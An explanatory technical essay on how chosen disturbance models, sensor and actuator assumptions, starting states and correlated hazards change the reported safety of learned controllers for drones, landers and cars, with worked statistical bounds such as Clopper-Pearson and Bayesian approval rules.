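# How the choice of disturbances and operating conditions changes the measured safety of learned controllers

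## What does it mean to say that a learned controller is 99 percent safe?

A learned controller, which control engineers also call a policy, is a rule that turns measurements into commands for motors, control surfaces or brakes. The rule is usually a neural network, and a training procedure fits it to data or simulated experience. Learned controllers now fly racing drones, land simulated aircraft and spin cars through emergency turns. Before anyone relies on a controller, someone has to find out how often it fails. The usual method is to run the controlled system many times, mostly in simulation, and count the failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this kind of testing safety validation. They define a failure as any violation of a specification, and testers typically use simulation to find the disturbances that cause one.

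The counting produces a figure such as "99 percent safe", which describes the controller under the winds, sensor errors and starting positions chosen for the test. Under different winds, the figure can change even if the network's weights stay the same.

### From the control loop to a verdict

Take a small vehicle coming down to land. At each instant it has a state: horizontal position, altitude, two velocities, pitch angle and pitch rate. Sensors turn the state into a measurement, which is never quite the state, because every reading carries some noise. The policy maps the measurement to a command, here a thrust and an elevator setting. Actuators carry out the command, more or less. The wind pushes, the vehicle moves, and the cycle starts again from the new state. In symbols:

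$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, \xi_t), \qquad y_t = g(s_t, w_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(y_t)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $y$ the measurement, $w$ the sensor noise, $u$ the command and $\pi$ the policy, while $\xi$ combines wind, actuator variation and any other disturbances to the motion. The lander comes from *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026), where the policy acts directly on the state. The separate measurement equation follows *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022). It is useful because a gust and a sensor error enter the loop at different places.

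The loop is closed, so each command affects the next measurement. A small error can shrink or grow depending on how the policy responds, so testers run the whole loop rather than only inspecting the network.

A rollout is one complete run, from the starting state to touchdown, crash or timeout. Jiang and Yang score a rollout as safe only if the vehicle meets every limit they set. In the simulator's units, it must touch down within 0.20 of the target position, at a vertical speed of at most 0.15, with its horizontal speed within 0.15 of the desired value and its pitch within 0.10, and both legs must register contact. A vehicle that lands on the exact spot but too hard therefore gets the same score as one that tumbles. Position, speed and pitch also affect one another through the vehicle's motion, so multiplying their separate pass rates does not give the rate of safe runs.

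A controller's measured safety can depend heavily on how testers define success. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned policy for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. They scored 1,152 simulated trials in two ways. The score built into their test harness accepted any final heading within 25 degrees of the target, and 156 trials passed. Their own test required the car to be within 10 degrees of the target while the controller was still active, and to have stopped rotating and sliding at hand-over; 195 trials passed. Only 80 trials passed both. The built-in score ranked one of the twelve settings best, with a success rate of 54.2 percent, but no trial in that setting completed the turn under their own test. The car had been stopping short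 of the target heading, then coasting through the last degrees after the controller disengaged.

A yes-or-no verdict also omits how close a run came to the safety limit. Cleaveland and colleagues record this margin as a robustness value for each run, such as a model car's distance from the wall, which distinguishes a comfortable pass from a narrow one. But "99 percent safe" counts only yes-or-no verdicts, so we will assume here that everyone agrees on the limits.

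### Reliability is an average over conditions

Write $z$ for the operating condition of a run: the wind, the sensor noise, the behaviour of the actuators, the starting state. Hold $z$ fixed, repeat the run many times, and the fraction of safe runs approaches the conditional reliability $p(z)$. Now let $z$ vary from run to run according to a probability distribution $G$. The reliability under $G$ is the average of the conditional reliabilities, each weighted by how often its condition occurs:

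$$p(z) = P(\text{safe run} \mid \pi, z), \qquad R(G) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G}\,[\,p(z)\,]$$

Jiang and Yang use this formulation but say "capability" instead of "reliability". The policy, the vehicle and the agreed limits determine $p(z)$, while the tester chooses the distribution $G$. The reliability of a single frozen policy therefore depends on $G$, and the tester can obtain any value between the lowest and highest $p(z)$ by choosing $G$.

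Suppose a landing controller lands safely in 99.9 percent of runs in calm air, 99 percent in moderate wind and 80 percent in strong wind. At site A, which is sheltered, 80 percent of runs are in calm air, 19 percent in moderate wind and 1 percent in strong wind. At site B, which is exposed, the shares are 50, 35 and 15 percent. The controller would land safely in about 99.5 percent of all runs at site A and 96.6 percent at site B.

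| Wind | Unsafe runs in this wind | Share of runs at A | Contribution to failure at A | Share of runs at B | Contribution to failure at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Moderate | 1% | 19% | 0.19% | 35% | 0.35% |
| Strong | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 15% | 3.00% |
| All | | 100% | 0.47% | 100% | 3.40% |

The same controller fails in 0.47 percent of landings at A and 3.4 percent at B, about seven times as often. An operator could truthfully advertise it as "better than 99 percent safe" based on the results at A, but at B it is only 96.6 percent safe.

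The failure rate is most sensitive to the frequency of strong wind, the rare condition. Strong wind makes up 1 percent of runs at site A but causes over 40 percent of the failures there. Each percentage point of strong wind that replaces calm adds about 0.2 points to the failure rate, so safety at site A would fall to 99 percent if strong wind made up about 3.7 percent of runs. Slight errors in the calm and moderate shares matter little, but a tester who mistakes 1 percent of strong wind for 4 percent more than doubles the measured failure rate.

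The choice of $G$ can also change which of two controllers looks safer. For example, a second controller might land safely in 99.5 percent of calm runs, 99 percent of moderate ones and 95 percent of strong ones. It would fail in 0.64 percent of runs at A, more often than the first controller, but in 1.35 percent at B, much less often than the first.

The policy alone does not fix $p(z)$, because "strong wind" covers many different gust histories. If $z$ recorded every gust and every sensor error, a deterministic policy would either land or not, and $p(z)$ would be 0 or 1. The 80 percent is an average over the gusts that the tester's wind model produces under that label. The example assumes that strong wind at B is the same as strong wind at A, only more frequent. If gusts at B are sharper, the 80 percent is wrong too, and reweighting the table will not correct it.

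### What "certified" can mean

People use "certified" for at least three kinds of claim about a learned controller, and the choice of conditions plays a different role in each.

A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on reliability that is computed from a finite number of runs and holds with a stated confidence. For example, we might conclude with 95 percent confidence that the lander is safe in at least 99 percent of runs under site A's winds. We need the bound because we can observe only the success rate in a sample, not $R(G)$. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) likewise distinguishes population risk, the expected loss over the distribution, from empirical risk, the average loss over the available data. Jiang and Yang's rule for approving a lander after a limited number of test runs is also a statistical claim, and they say explicitly that it is not formal certification.

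A *mathematical proof* covers every disturbance in some set and involves no probabilities. For example, it might show that the modelled lander touches down within limits in all winds up to 8 metres per second. A proof doesn't need $G$, but someone still has to choose the set. One common method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that shrinks along every possible motion of the system and so forces it to settle. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses "certified" in this sense, and notes that exact verification methods are harder to apply to larger state spaces and networks. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats sampling-based estimates of failure probability and formal reachability analysis as separate families of techniques.

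*Approval by an authority* is a legal act. Under Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the European Union's aviation safety law, as published by the Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), the design of an aviation product must be certified and receives a type certificate. Changes to the design must also be certified. The rules for learned components are still being written. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments as of September 2026. A concept paper of June 2026 extended the agency's work to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many of these controllers.

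An authority may accept a statistical bound or a proof as evidence, but neither is an approval. A 99 percent bound under site A's winds also does not imply that the lander survives every wind in any particular set. When a paper calls its controller certified, the reader has to check whether that means a statistical bound, a proof or an approval, and which conditions it covers.

### Training, validation and deployment

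Three distributions of operating conditions matter here. The training distribution generates the runs the policy learned from. The validation distribution generates the test runs and is the $G$ in any reported reliability. The deployment distribution describes the conditions the vehicle meets in use.

Jiang and Yang keep training and validation apart in one respect: they freeze the policy first and only then generate fresh runs to score it, because the training runs may flatter it. This is sound practice, and it guards against a policy that merely did well on the particular runs it practised on. It does not guard against the wrong wind. Fresh draws from an unrepresentative distribution are still unrepresentative. (What they call randomized deployment conditions are, in the terms used here, a validation distribution, since the runs take place in a simulator.)

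*L1-DRAC* (2025) lists several reasons the distributions can differ: a simulator that misrepresents the real system, different starting conditions, and data generated by another control policy. Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the real system obeys the same equations as the model, but that the disturbances and sensor noise follow different distributions. They acknowledge that this assumption may be too favorable to the model, and treat separately the case where the real system has different dynamics.

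A mismatch between training and validation conditions lowers the test score, but a mismatch between validation and deployment conditions does not affect it. The reported safety is still 99 percent, and the difference appears only once the vehicle is in service.

The J-turn policy is an example of the visible kind. Its developers had reported 90.11 percent success under the training conditions, which were dry asphalt and a single starting state. On a grid of conditions that training never varied, Chandra Shekar and colleagues found that 18.7 percent of trials completed the turn, and 16.9 percent also met the requirement to be settled at hand-over. They attribute almost all of the drop to the test conditions, but the grid's design calls for some caution. It gives equal weight to every combination of weather, starting delay and other factors, although these combinations are not equally common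 on real roads. It also varies two of the policy's own switching thresholds, which is closer to testing twelve similar policies than testing one policy in new surroundings. Six of the twelve threshold settings never passed. But even the best setting passed only 56.2 percent of its 96 trials, so the conditions probably do explain a good part of the drop.

### Why learned controllers raise the question sharply

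An engineer can assess a classical linear controller by its stability margins as well as by test runs. The gain margin is how far the amplification around the loop can rise before the system becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the corresponding limit for delay. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that US Federal Aviation Administration regulations include such margins, and that standard training gives neural controllers no guarantee about the closed loop. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) found its neural autopilot hard to analyse with linear theory and computed the margins numerically instead. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) calls the lack of guarantees a significant obstacle to safety-critical use.

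This gap does not affect every learned controller. Junnarkar and colleagues train a network with a correction step that restores a required margin whenever a training step violates it. Their method applies to linear systems with certain bounded uncertainties and nonlinearities. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds a network to a conventional flight controller while preserving that controller's stability. Classical margins also have limits. Junnarkar and colleagues note that a system with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable under an arbitrarily small simultaneous change in gain and phase. Margins also do not measure reliability, since a gust that demands more thrust than the motors can deliver will bring down even a vehicle with excellent margins.

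Training rewards good behaviour in the conditions it samples and does not directly shape what the network does elsewhere. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) even calls a learned controller's behaviour outside its training distribution unconstrained. That behaviour can still be good. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) cites evidence that learned control has its largest advantage over classical optimal control under effects the designer's model left out, such as wind. However, *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) finds that when both kinds of quadrotor controller get equally careful treatment, the gaps between them are much smaller than earlier work claimed.

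The $p(z)$ of a classical controller can fall just as steeply. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) flew a simulated racing drone under a classical PID controller with fixed gains. The drone crashed in every windy run but in no calm ones. Huang attributes the crashes to gains carried over from a different drone. A second classical controller, with gains tuned once on the racing drone in calm air, did not crash in any of the winds.

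## What do models of wind, sensor noise, actuators and starting states assume?

To draw one test run from $G$, a simulator needs a wind history, a stream of sensor errors, a set of actuator properties and a starting state. Each is generated from a formula, which fixes the shape of the disturbance, and a range or distribution for the numbers in the formula. A tester can get either part wrong. A tester who leaves a quantity out also assumes that it never varies. In his wind experiments, Huang kept the motor limits and drag coefficients of a standard simulator in every run and changed only the air velocity. This isolates the effect of wind well, but the resulting crash rates don't account for motor aging.

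### Single gusts and continuous turbulence

The simplest wind model is one smooth gust. In the 1-cosine model the gust speed climbs from zero to a peak and falls back along one period of a cosine:

$$w_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_m\,(1-\cos\theta), \qquad \theta = 2\pi s/d_m$$

Here $s$ is the distance the vehicle has travelled into the gust, $w_m$ the peak speed and $d_m$ the length of the gust, so the angle $\theta$ makes one full turn between the near edge and the far edge. In a mean wind of 8 metres per second, a 5-metre gust takes about 0.6 seconds to pass a hovering drone and a 50-metre gust takes about 6. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives the same shape for structural loads on airliners. Moorhouse and Heffley, in *The Status of Military Specifications with Regard to Atmospheric Turbulence*, describe a variant in the American military specification MIL-F-8785C. It contains only half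 the period, so the wind rises and stays up unless the tester adds a second half to bring it down. Huang cites that specification but uses the full period. Two test reports can therefore both mention a 1-cosine gust when one vehicle ends up in calm air and the other in a steady wind.

A single gust takes little compute to simulate and can be repeated exactly, but real gusts follow one another. Peckham, in *A Summary of Atmospheric Turbulence Recorded by NATO Aircraft*, criticised the discrete gusts of older structural design for this reason, and also because designers assumed a single wavelength and considered only the aircraft's vertical movement. Varying $d_m$ addresses the wavelength problem but requires choosing a range. Huang writes that quadrotors respond most to gusts between one and ten rotor diameters long. For the 5-inch propellers of his racing drone, that would be roughly 0.13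 to 1.3 metres, but his test gusts were 5 to 50 metres long.

Dryden turbulence is continuous. It starts from white noise, a random signal that has equal power at every frequency and no memory of its own past, and passes it through a filter that gives it some memory. For the gust component along the direction of travel, the filter amounts to one line of code per time step:

$$u_{k+1} = \rho\,u_k + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_k, \qquad \rho = e^{-V\Delta t/L}$$

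The new gust speed $u_{k+1}$ is a fraction $\rho$ of the old one plus a Gaussian random number $\eta_k$ drawn at each step. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the turbulence, $V$ is the speed of the air past the vehicle, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $L$ is the distance over which gusts stay similar. With Huang's values ($L$ = 10 metres, $V$ = 8 metres per second and 30 steps per second), $\rho$ is about 0.974, and a gust fades over roughly 1.25 seconds.

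A turbulence length scale that suits one vehicle can be badly wrong for another. The US rule for airliner structures, in eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, sets the scale at 2,500 feet. An airliner flying at 230 metres per second crosses that distance in about three seconds. The same stretch of air would take about a minute and a half to pass a drone hovering in a wind of 8 metres per second, so the drone would experience the turbulence as an almost steady breeze.

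The von Kármán model has the same two parameters but spreads the energy differently over large and small gusts. Its spectrum, which records how much each spatial frequency $\Omega$ contributes to the variance, is

$$\Phi_u(\Omega) = \sigma^2\,\frac{2L}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{\left[1+(1.339\,L\,\Omega)^2\right]^{5/6}}$$

At high frequencies the von Kármán spectrum falls off as $\Omega^{-5/3}$, as physical turbulence does, whereas the Dryden spectrum falls off as $\Omega^{-2}$. The von Kármán model has 1.3 times the power of the Dryden model at $L\Omega = 10$ and 2.9 times at $L\Omega = 100$. No simple filter can reproduce the fractional exponent exactly, so Huang adds up many sine waves instead. Moorhouse and Heffley thought the extra accuracy mattered only if the relevant frequencies were at least about ten times the frequency where the spectrum bends.

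Measurements favour the von Kármán form. Jones, Mielke and Jones (1970), in *Low Altitude Atmospheric Turbulence LO-LOCAT Phase III*, analysed about 150 hours of data that an instrumented jet gathered between 100 and 1,000 feet above mountains, desert and plains. Von Kármán spectra fitted best at all wavelengths below 15,000 feet. The turbulence was also basically stationary within each sample of four and a half minutes, meaning that its statistics did not change over time, as both models assume.

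These turbulence models also assume Gaussian gusts without organised structure such as a vortex. Under the frozen-field assumption, they treat the turbulence as a fixed pattern that the vehicle flies through. The documentation of MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Discrete)* limits this assumption to cases where the wind and the turbulence are small compared with the aircraft's ground speed. A hovering drone has no ground speed, so it does not meet this condition. A simulator can instead move the frozen pattern past the drone at wind speed, but real eddies change as they travel.

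### Vortices, gust fronts and simulated air

Huang's next level adds the missing structures by hand. One is a vortex, in which air circles a core of radius $r_c$ at a speed that depends on the distance $r$ from the centre:

$$v(r) = \frac{\Gamma_0}{2\pi r}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-(r/r_c)^2}\bigr)$$

The speed is zero at the centre, peaks just outside the core radius and then falls with distance; $\Gamma_0$ sets the strength. The other structure is a gust front, a smoothed jump in wind speed that sweeps across the vehicle. Huang chooses the strengths and sizes so that the overall turbulence intensity still matches its target while more of the variance comes from rare, large excursions. The modeller decides how big and how frequent the vortices are, and the model gives no physical reason for those choices.

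Large-eddy simulation solves the equations of motion of air on a grid and approximates only the effect of eddies too small for the grid. The simulated flow produces streaks, bursts and differences between directions without the modeller having to add them. At a height of about 10 metres, vertical fluctuations in Huang's simulation were only 0.6 times as strong as those along the wind, while his Dryden and von Kármán winds fluctuated equally in all directions. A phrase like "10 percent turbulence" can also be imprecise, because the percentage depends on height. In the simulation, fluctuations were 10 percent of the mean wind at 10 metres but about 23 percent at 1.2 metres, close to where the drone hovered.

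Even so, the simulated wind field has cells 0.78 metres wide, so it leaves out eddies as small as the racing drone, which measures 0.22 metres from tip to tip. It also leaves out uneven ground and updraughts from sun-warmed surfaces. Huang simulated one record at one wind speed and scaled it for the others. His first record, 300 seconds long, was too short to be reliable, and its two halves differed by as much as 40 percent at the heights that mattered. Doubling the length cut the gap to about 5 percent. The longer record still holds only about 165 independent samples of turbulence, which is enough to estimate a variance but far too few to show how often a one-in-ten-thousand gust arrives.

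None of these wind fields includes the effects of buildings. *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace* (2026) lists wakes, wind shear and rooftop flows among the safety concerns for low flight in cities. To get a wind distribution for a delivery drone, a tester would need to know these flows for the streets where the drone will fly.

### How far real wind departs from the Gaussian

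In two studies, large, sudden changes in wind speed were far more frequent than a Gaussian distribution would give. *On the statistics of wind gusts* examined 275 hours of wind measured in October 1997 by an anemometer 20 metres above the ground at Emden, near the German North Sea coast. Changes over 4 seconds had a standard deviation of 0.8 metres per second. Changes seven times as large, 5.6 metres per second, were about a million times more frequent than in a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation. The paper gives the example of a gust that comes five times a day but would come once in 500 years if the wind were Gaussian. For changes over 3 seconds, *Wind Energy and the Turbulent Nature of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer* (2012) puts the factor at ten million. The gusts are still rare, and the ratios are so large mainly because the Gaussian probability at seven standard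 deviations is close to one in a trillion.

Part of the excess comes from pooling calm and windy hours. *On the statistics of wind gusts* sorted the changes by mean wind speed, in bands about 1 metre per second wide, and found much thinner tails. Over longer intervals, they approached the Gaussian shape, much as they do in a wind tunnel. *Statistical analysis of wind speed fluctuation and increments* (2008) similarly found that fluctuations around a given mean speed followed a symmetric Gaussian whose standard deviation was proportional to that speed. A Gaussian model therefore reproduces a fair part of the heavy tail if the tester draws a realistic mean wind for each run and scales the turbulence to match, but not if the tester uses the same turbulence strength for every run.

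The rest of the excess remains at short intervals. According to *Emergence of skewed non-Gaussian distributions of velocity increments in isotropic turbulence* (2018), velocity differences between nearby points are skewed and heavy-tailed even in perfectly uniform turbulence, and the skew follows from a law of Kolmogorov's. Field records disagree about long intervals. *An Empirical Investigation of Scaling Behavior in the Atmospheric Turbulence* (2012) found nearly Gaussian changes beyond ten minutes at a site in Inner Mongolia, while *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds* reports heavy tails that persist at large scales. The two papers agree about short intervals, which matter more for a drone whose test run lasts a minute or less.

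Gusts also cluster. At Emden the waiting times between strong gusts followed a power law, with bursts and long lulls. The wind-tunnel data did not show this pattern. Clustering affects even methods that don't assume Gaussian noise. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers assume Gaussian noise largely to keep the computation tractable, and that this assumption fits a drone in turbulence poorly. The paper's method works from samples of the disturbance and needs no formula for it, but it requires the distribution to stay the same over time, and samples from a lull would not represent the burst that follows.

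Even a long measured record covers only some conditions. The jet that Jones and colleagues relied on met gusts of up to 76.9 feet per second (23 metres per second), but it gathered no data at night or in storms, so its record leaves out the weather where the worst wind would be. Jones and colleagues warn that a complete model has to correct for the missing weather with data from elsewhere.

If a controller fails whenever a disturbance exceeds its mean by a given number of standard deviations, and the mean and variance are fixed, the chance of failure depends only on the shape of the distribution. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom has power-law tails. Both arise when a Gaussian's variance varies at random, as it does between calm and windy hours. The last row gives the highest chance of failure possible under any distribution with the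 same mean and variance. It comes from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of exceeding the mean by $k$ standard deviations at $1/(1+k^2)$.

| Shape of the disturbance | Fails beyond 1 standard deviation | Fails beyond 2 | Fails beyond 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Laplace | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.17% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.31% |
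| Worst case (Cantelli) | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |

For the controller that withstands four standard deviations, switching from Gaussian to Laplace disturbances multiplies failures by about 55, and switching to Student's t multiplies them by nearly 100. For the weak controller that fails beyond one standard deviation, the heavier-tailed distributions reduce the failure rate because they also put more probability near the mean. The better a controller is, the more its measured reliability depends on the part of the distribution that test data cover worst. If a run contains 100 independent disturbances and any one of them can cause failure, the failure rates in the last column rise to 0.3 percent for the Gaussian, 16 percent for the Laplace and 27 percent for Student's t.

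Moorhouse and Heffley knew that large gusts are more common in reality than in a Gaussian model. Pilots in simulators had also noticed that a Gaussian gust in one direction is soon followed by one in the other, so they could leave the controls alone. Engineers had already built models with patchier turbulence, including one that redraws the variance and length scale of Dryden turbulence at random. These models made results vary more from run to run. Moorhouse and Heffley still argued against using one elaborate model for every purpose, because a test needs only the features to which the aircraft and its task respond. That advice is sensible for comparing two designs, but less reassuring when the test is meant to measure a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

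### Sensor errors and disturbances that persist

Simulated sensors often get white Gaussian noise, a fresh and independent error at every reading. In one set of tests, *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.025 or 0.05 to every state variable of a simulated cart that balances a pole. A fuller model of one measurement would be

$$y_t = s_t + b + d_t + \epsilon_t$$

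where $\epsilon_t$ is the white noise, $b$ is a bias that stays constant for the whole run, and $d_t$ is a drift that wanders slowly, for instance by adding a small random step each time. Dropouts need a separate rule, since the policy then receives no new reading at all and has to act on an old one. A drone at 10 metres per second that loses its position signal for 0.3 seconds is 3 metres away from its last known position.

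White noise is the mildest of these errors because averaging reduces it. For example, if an altimeter takes 100 readings a second, each with a white-noise error of 10 centimetres, the average over one second is off by about 1 centimetre. A constant bias of 10 centimetres would remain however many readings were averaged.

The same arithmetic applies to any persistent disturbance, including wind. Suppose that at each of 100 time steps a push changes the vehicle's velocity by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the pushes are independent, their variances add, so the velocity error after 100 steps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\,\sigma = 10\sigma$. If the first push repeats unchanged at every step, the standard deviation is $100\sigma$. Dryden turbulence gives about $70\sigma$, using Huang's length scale, wind and step rate and assuming a push proportional to the gust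 speed. A test that replaces this turbulence with white noise of the same strength therefore understates the velocity error by a factor of about seven.

All this leaves out the controller's reaction. Once the controller reacts, a slow push can be easier to handle than a fast one, because there is time to detect and counteract it. Huang points out that a position controller removes the steady drag of a constant wind only if it has integral action, meaning that it accumulates past errors and corrects for the total. A policy without any such memory keeps a constant offset. Feedback can't correct for a biased sensor, however, because a policy that tracks the biased readings more closely steers the vehicle more precisely to the wrong place.

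Errors can also depend on the system's state. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* includes a second noise model in which the standard deviation grows with the cart's position and speed and with the pole's rate of rotation. For components that estimate position from camera images, *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) models the worst-case error as a linear function of the state, and argues that this is less conservative than the usual Gaussian noise or a single fixed bound. For example, if a camera's error is 5 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre and 50 centimetres at 10 metres, a fixed bound for the whole approach has to be 50 centimetres, which may rule out an acceptable touchdown.

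*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) describes real perception errors as structured: they depend on viewpoint, the object's pose and whether something blocks the view, and they can be heavy-tailed. Its experiments instead add Gaussian noise to an object's position, and this noise is mostly independent from one step to the next. Independent noise does not capture, for example, that an obstruction hiding the target in one frame will very likely hide it in the next. The paper leaves open whether its findings hold for real perception.

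### Actuators

For actuators, a tester usually picks a range for each property and draws a value from it at the start of every run. For example, mass might vary within 20 percent of nominal, motor effectiveness between 70 and 100 percent, and delay up to 40 milliseconds. This approach is typical of domain randomization, which redraws the physical parameters for every training episode. The ranges assume that no value falls outside them, uniform draws assume that a badly worn motor is as likely as a new one, and separate draws assume that the properties are independent.

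The same range can be harmless for one vehicle and dangerous for another. Huang's racing drone can produce thrust of 4.17 times its own weight, and his 27-gram drone 2.25 times. Hovering takes thrust equal to the drone's weight, which leaves the small drone a reserve of 1.25 times its weight. If its motors lose 30 percent of their effectiveness and it carries 20 percent more mass, that reserve falls by 70 percent, to 0.375 times its original weight. The same changes cut the racing drone's reserve by 46 percent, to 1.7 times its original weight. A wind that the small drone could withstand before these changes may now exceed its control authority, and in that wind $p(z)$ drops sharply.

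Delay bases each command on an older state, without reducing the available force. When the vehicle oscillates at 2 cycles per second, a 40-millisecond delay adds 29 degrees of phase lag, reducing the phase margin by the same amount. At 0.2 cycles per second, the same delay adds only 3 degrees. A delay range that is safe for a heavy, sluggish vehicle can therefore destabilise a small, quick one.

Wear is the hardest to express as a range because it only increases. A new fleet starts near full motor effectiveness and loses it over months. If the tester draws motor effectiveness uniformly between 70 and 100 percent, the measured reliability is an average over drones of mixed ages. It will be too low for the fleet's first month and too high for the oldest drones.

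### Starting states

The common choice for the starting state is a uniform box, with each coordinate drawn independently between a lower and an upper limit. If the six-component state of Jiang and Yang's lander were drawn this way, the chance that at least one component would lie in the outermost 5 percent at either end of its range would be $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47 percent. If the states reached in use instead cluster around the centre, as six independent Gaussians cut off at three standard deviations, only about 2.5 percent of them fall in that outer region. A controller that performs poorly near the edges will then look much worse when tested from the uniform box than it is in service.

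A box of starting states can also be too small and leave out the difficult starts. The J-turn policy's training runs are an extreme case, because they all began from a single state.

In service, a landing begins where the approach ended, so the distribution of starting states depends on the controller that flew the approach and the wind it flew in. A strong crosswind pushes the vehicle off its line during the approach and keeps blowing during the landing. If a tester draws the starting state from a box and draws the wind separately, the bad starting states will mostly be paired with mild winds, unlike in service.

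### Hazards that arrive together

In the crosswind landing, parts of the operating condition depend on each other, and this dependence can affect the result as much as the tails do. Suppose a strong wind and a blinded camera each occur in 5 percent of runs, and the controller fails only when both occur together. If the two hazards are independent, they coincide in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of runs, and the controller is 99.75 percent safe. If the same rainstorms always cause both, they coincide in 5 percent of runs, and the controller is 95 percent safe. The failure rate differs by a factor of twenty, even though the tester has measured the frequency of each hazard perfectly.

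A model that treats hazards as independent can underestimate how often they occur together, and the error grows with the number of hazards. If four properties are independent, all four will be in the worst tenth of their ranges in about one run in 10,000. But an old drone on a cold day may well have weak motors, a sagging battery, a slower response and a drifting sensor on every flight that day.

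Dependence between hazards can lower the failure rate. If each hazard occurs in 5 percent of runs and a controller fails whenever *either* is present, it fails in 9.75 percent of runs when the hazards are independent but only 5 percent when they always coincide. To tell which case applies, testers need records of wind and camera faults from the same flights, because separate records, however long, don't show how often the two occur together.

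## What does a guarantee computed from test runs cover?

Suppose a tester has chosen how to model the wind, sensors, actuators and starting states, which together define a validation distribution $G$. The tester runs the controller 300 times and sees two unsafe runs. The observed success rate is 99.3 percent, but another 300 runs might have included no unsafe runs, or five. A statistical guarantee accounts for this chance variation by replacing the observed rate with a lower bound, which is valid only if the runs meet certain requirements.

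### From a count of failures to a bound

If every run draws its operating condition afresh from $G$, regardless of what earlier runs drew, then the runs are independent and each is safe with the same probability, $R = R(G)$. The number of unsafe runs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of tails in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The chance of seeing at most $k$ unsafe runs is

$$P(\text{at most } k \text{ unsafe}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} (1-R)^j R^{\,n-j}$$

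With no failures, the sum reduces to $R^n$. A controller that is exactly 95 percent reliable completes 59 runs without a failure with probability $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 percent, and a less reliable controller has an even smaller chance. A tester who sees 59 safe runs out of 59 can therefore claim at least 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. Fifty-eight runs are not quite enough, because the probability is then 5.1 percent. At the same confidence level, 99 percent reliability requires 299 runs without a failure, and 99.9 percent requires 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

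If some runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson method finds the value of $R$ at which the sum above equals 5 percent, and uses it as the lower bound. For 2 failures in 300 runs, the bound is 97.9 percent. Each failure makes a given claim considerably more expensive:

| Unsafe runs seen | Runs needed to show 95% reliability | Runs needed to show 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
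| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Cleaveland and colleagues point out that a guarantee of this kind contains two probabilities. The 99 percent is a lower bound on the controller's reliability under $G$, and the 95 percent is the confidence in that bound. If many testers followed the same procedure, at most 5 percent of them would report a bound above the true reliability. More runs can raise the confidence, but they do not make the controller safer. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves that an organisation that approves a controller only when the bound meets the requirement will approve an inadequate controller at most 5 percent of the time. The 5 percent limit does not apply to rejecting adequate controllers. A controller with 99.5 percent reliability, which fails half as often as a 99 percent requirement allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing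 299 runs without a failure.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use Clopper-Pearson bounds in *CORE-RL* to test controllers that a vendor supplies as a black box. They reject the more familiar interval based on the normal distribution because it is unreliable when the failure rate is close to 0 or 1. When no run fails, that interval has zero width, so even a single safe run would imply perfect reliability. The Clopper-Pearson bound holds with at least the stated confidence for any number of runs, but it is somewhat conservative. According to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), it can require more runs than the stated confidence needs.

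### Approval by posterior probability

Jiang and Yang, two independent researchers, apply a Bayesian version of this calculation to learned landing controllers in a preprint of May 2026. They treat the unknown reliability as a random quantity. Before any test, every reliability between 0 and 100 percent counts as equally plausible, which is a Beta(1, 1) distribution. After $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe runs, the updated (posterior) distribution is Beta($1+S$, $1+F$). From it they compute the approval probability, which is the probability that the reliability is at least 95 percent:

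$$q_n = P(R \geq 0.95 \mid S \text{ safe}, F \text{ unsafe})$$

The test procedure approves the controller if $q_n$ reaches 0.95, rejects it if $q_n$ falls to 0.05, and otherwise runs it once more. The procedure takes at least 30 runs and at most 100.

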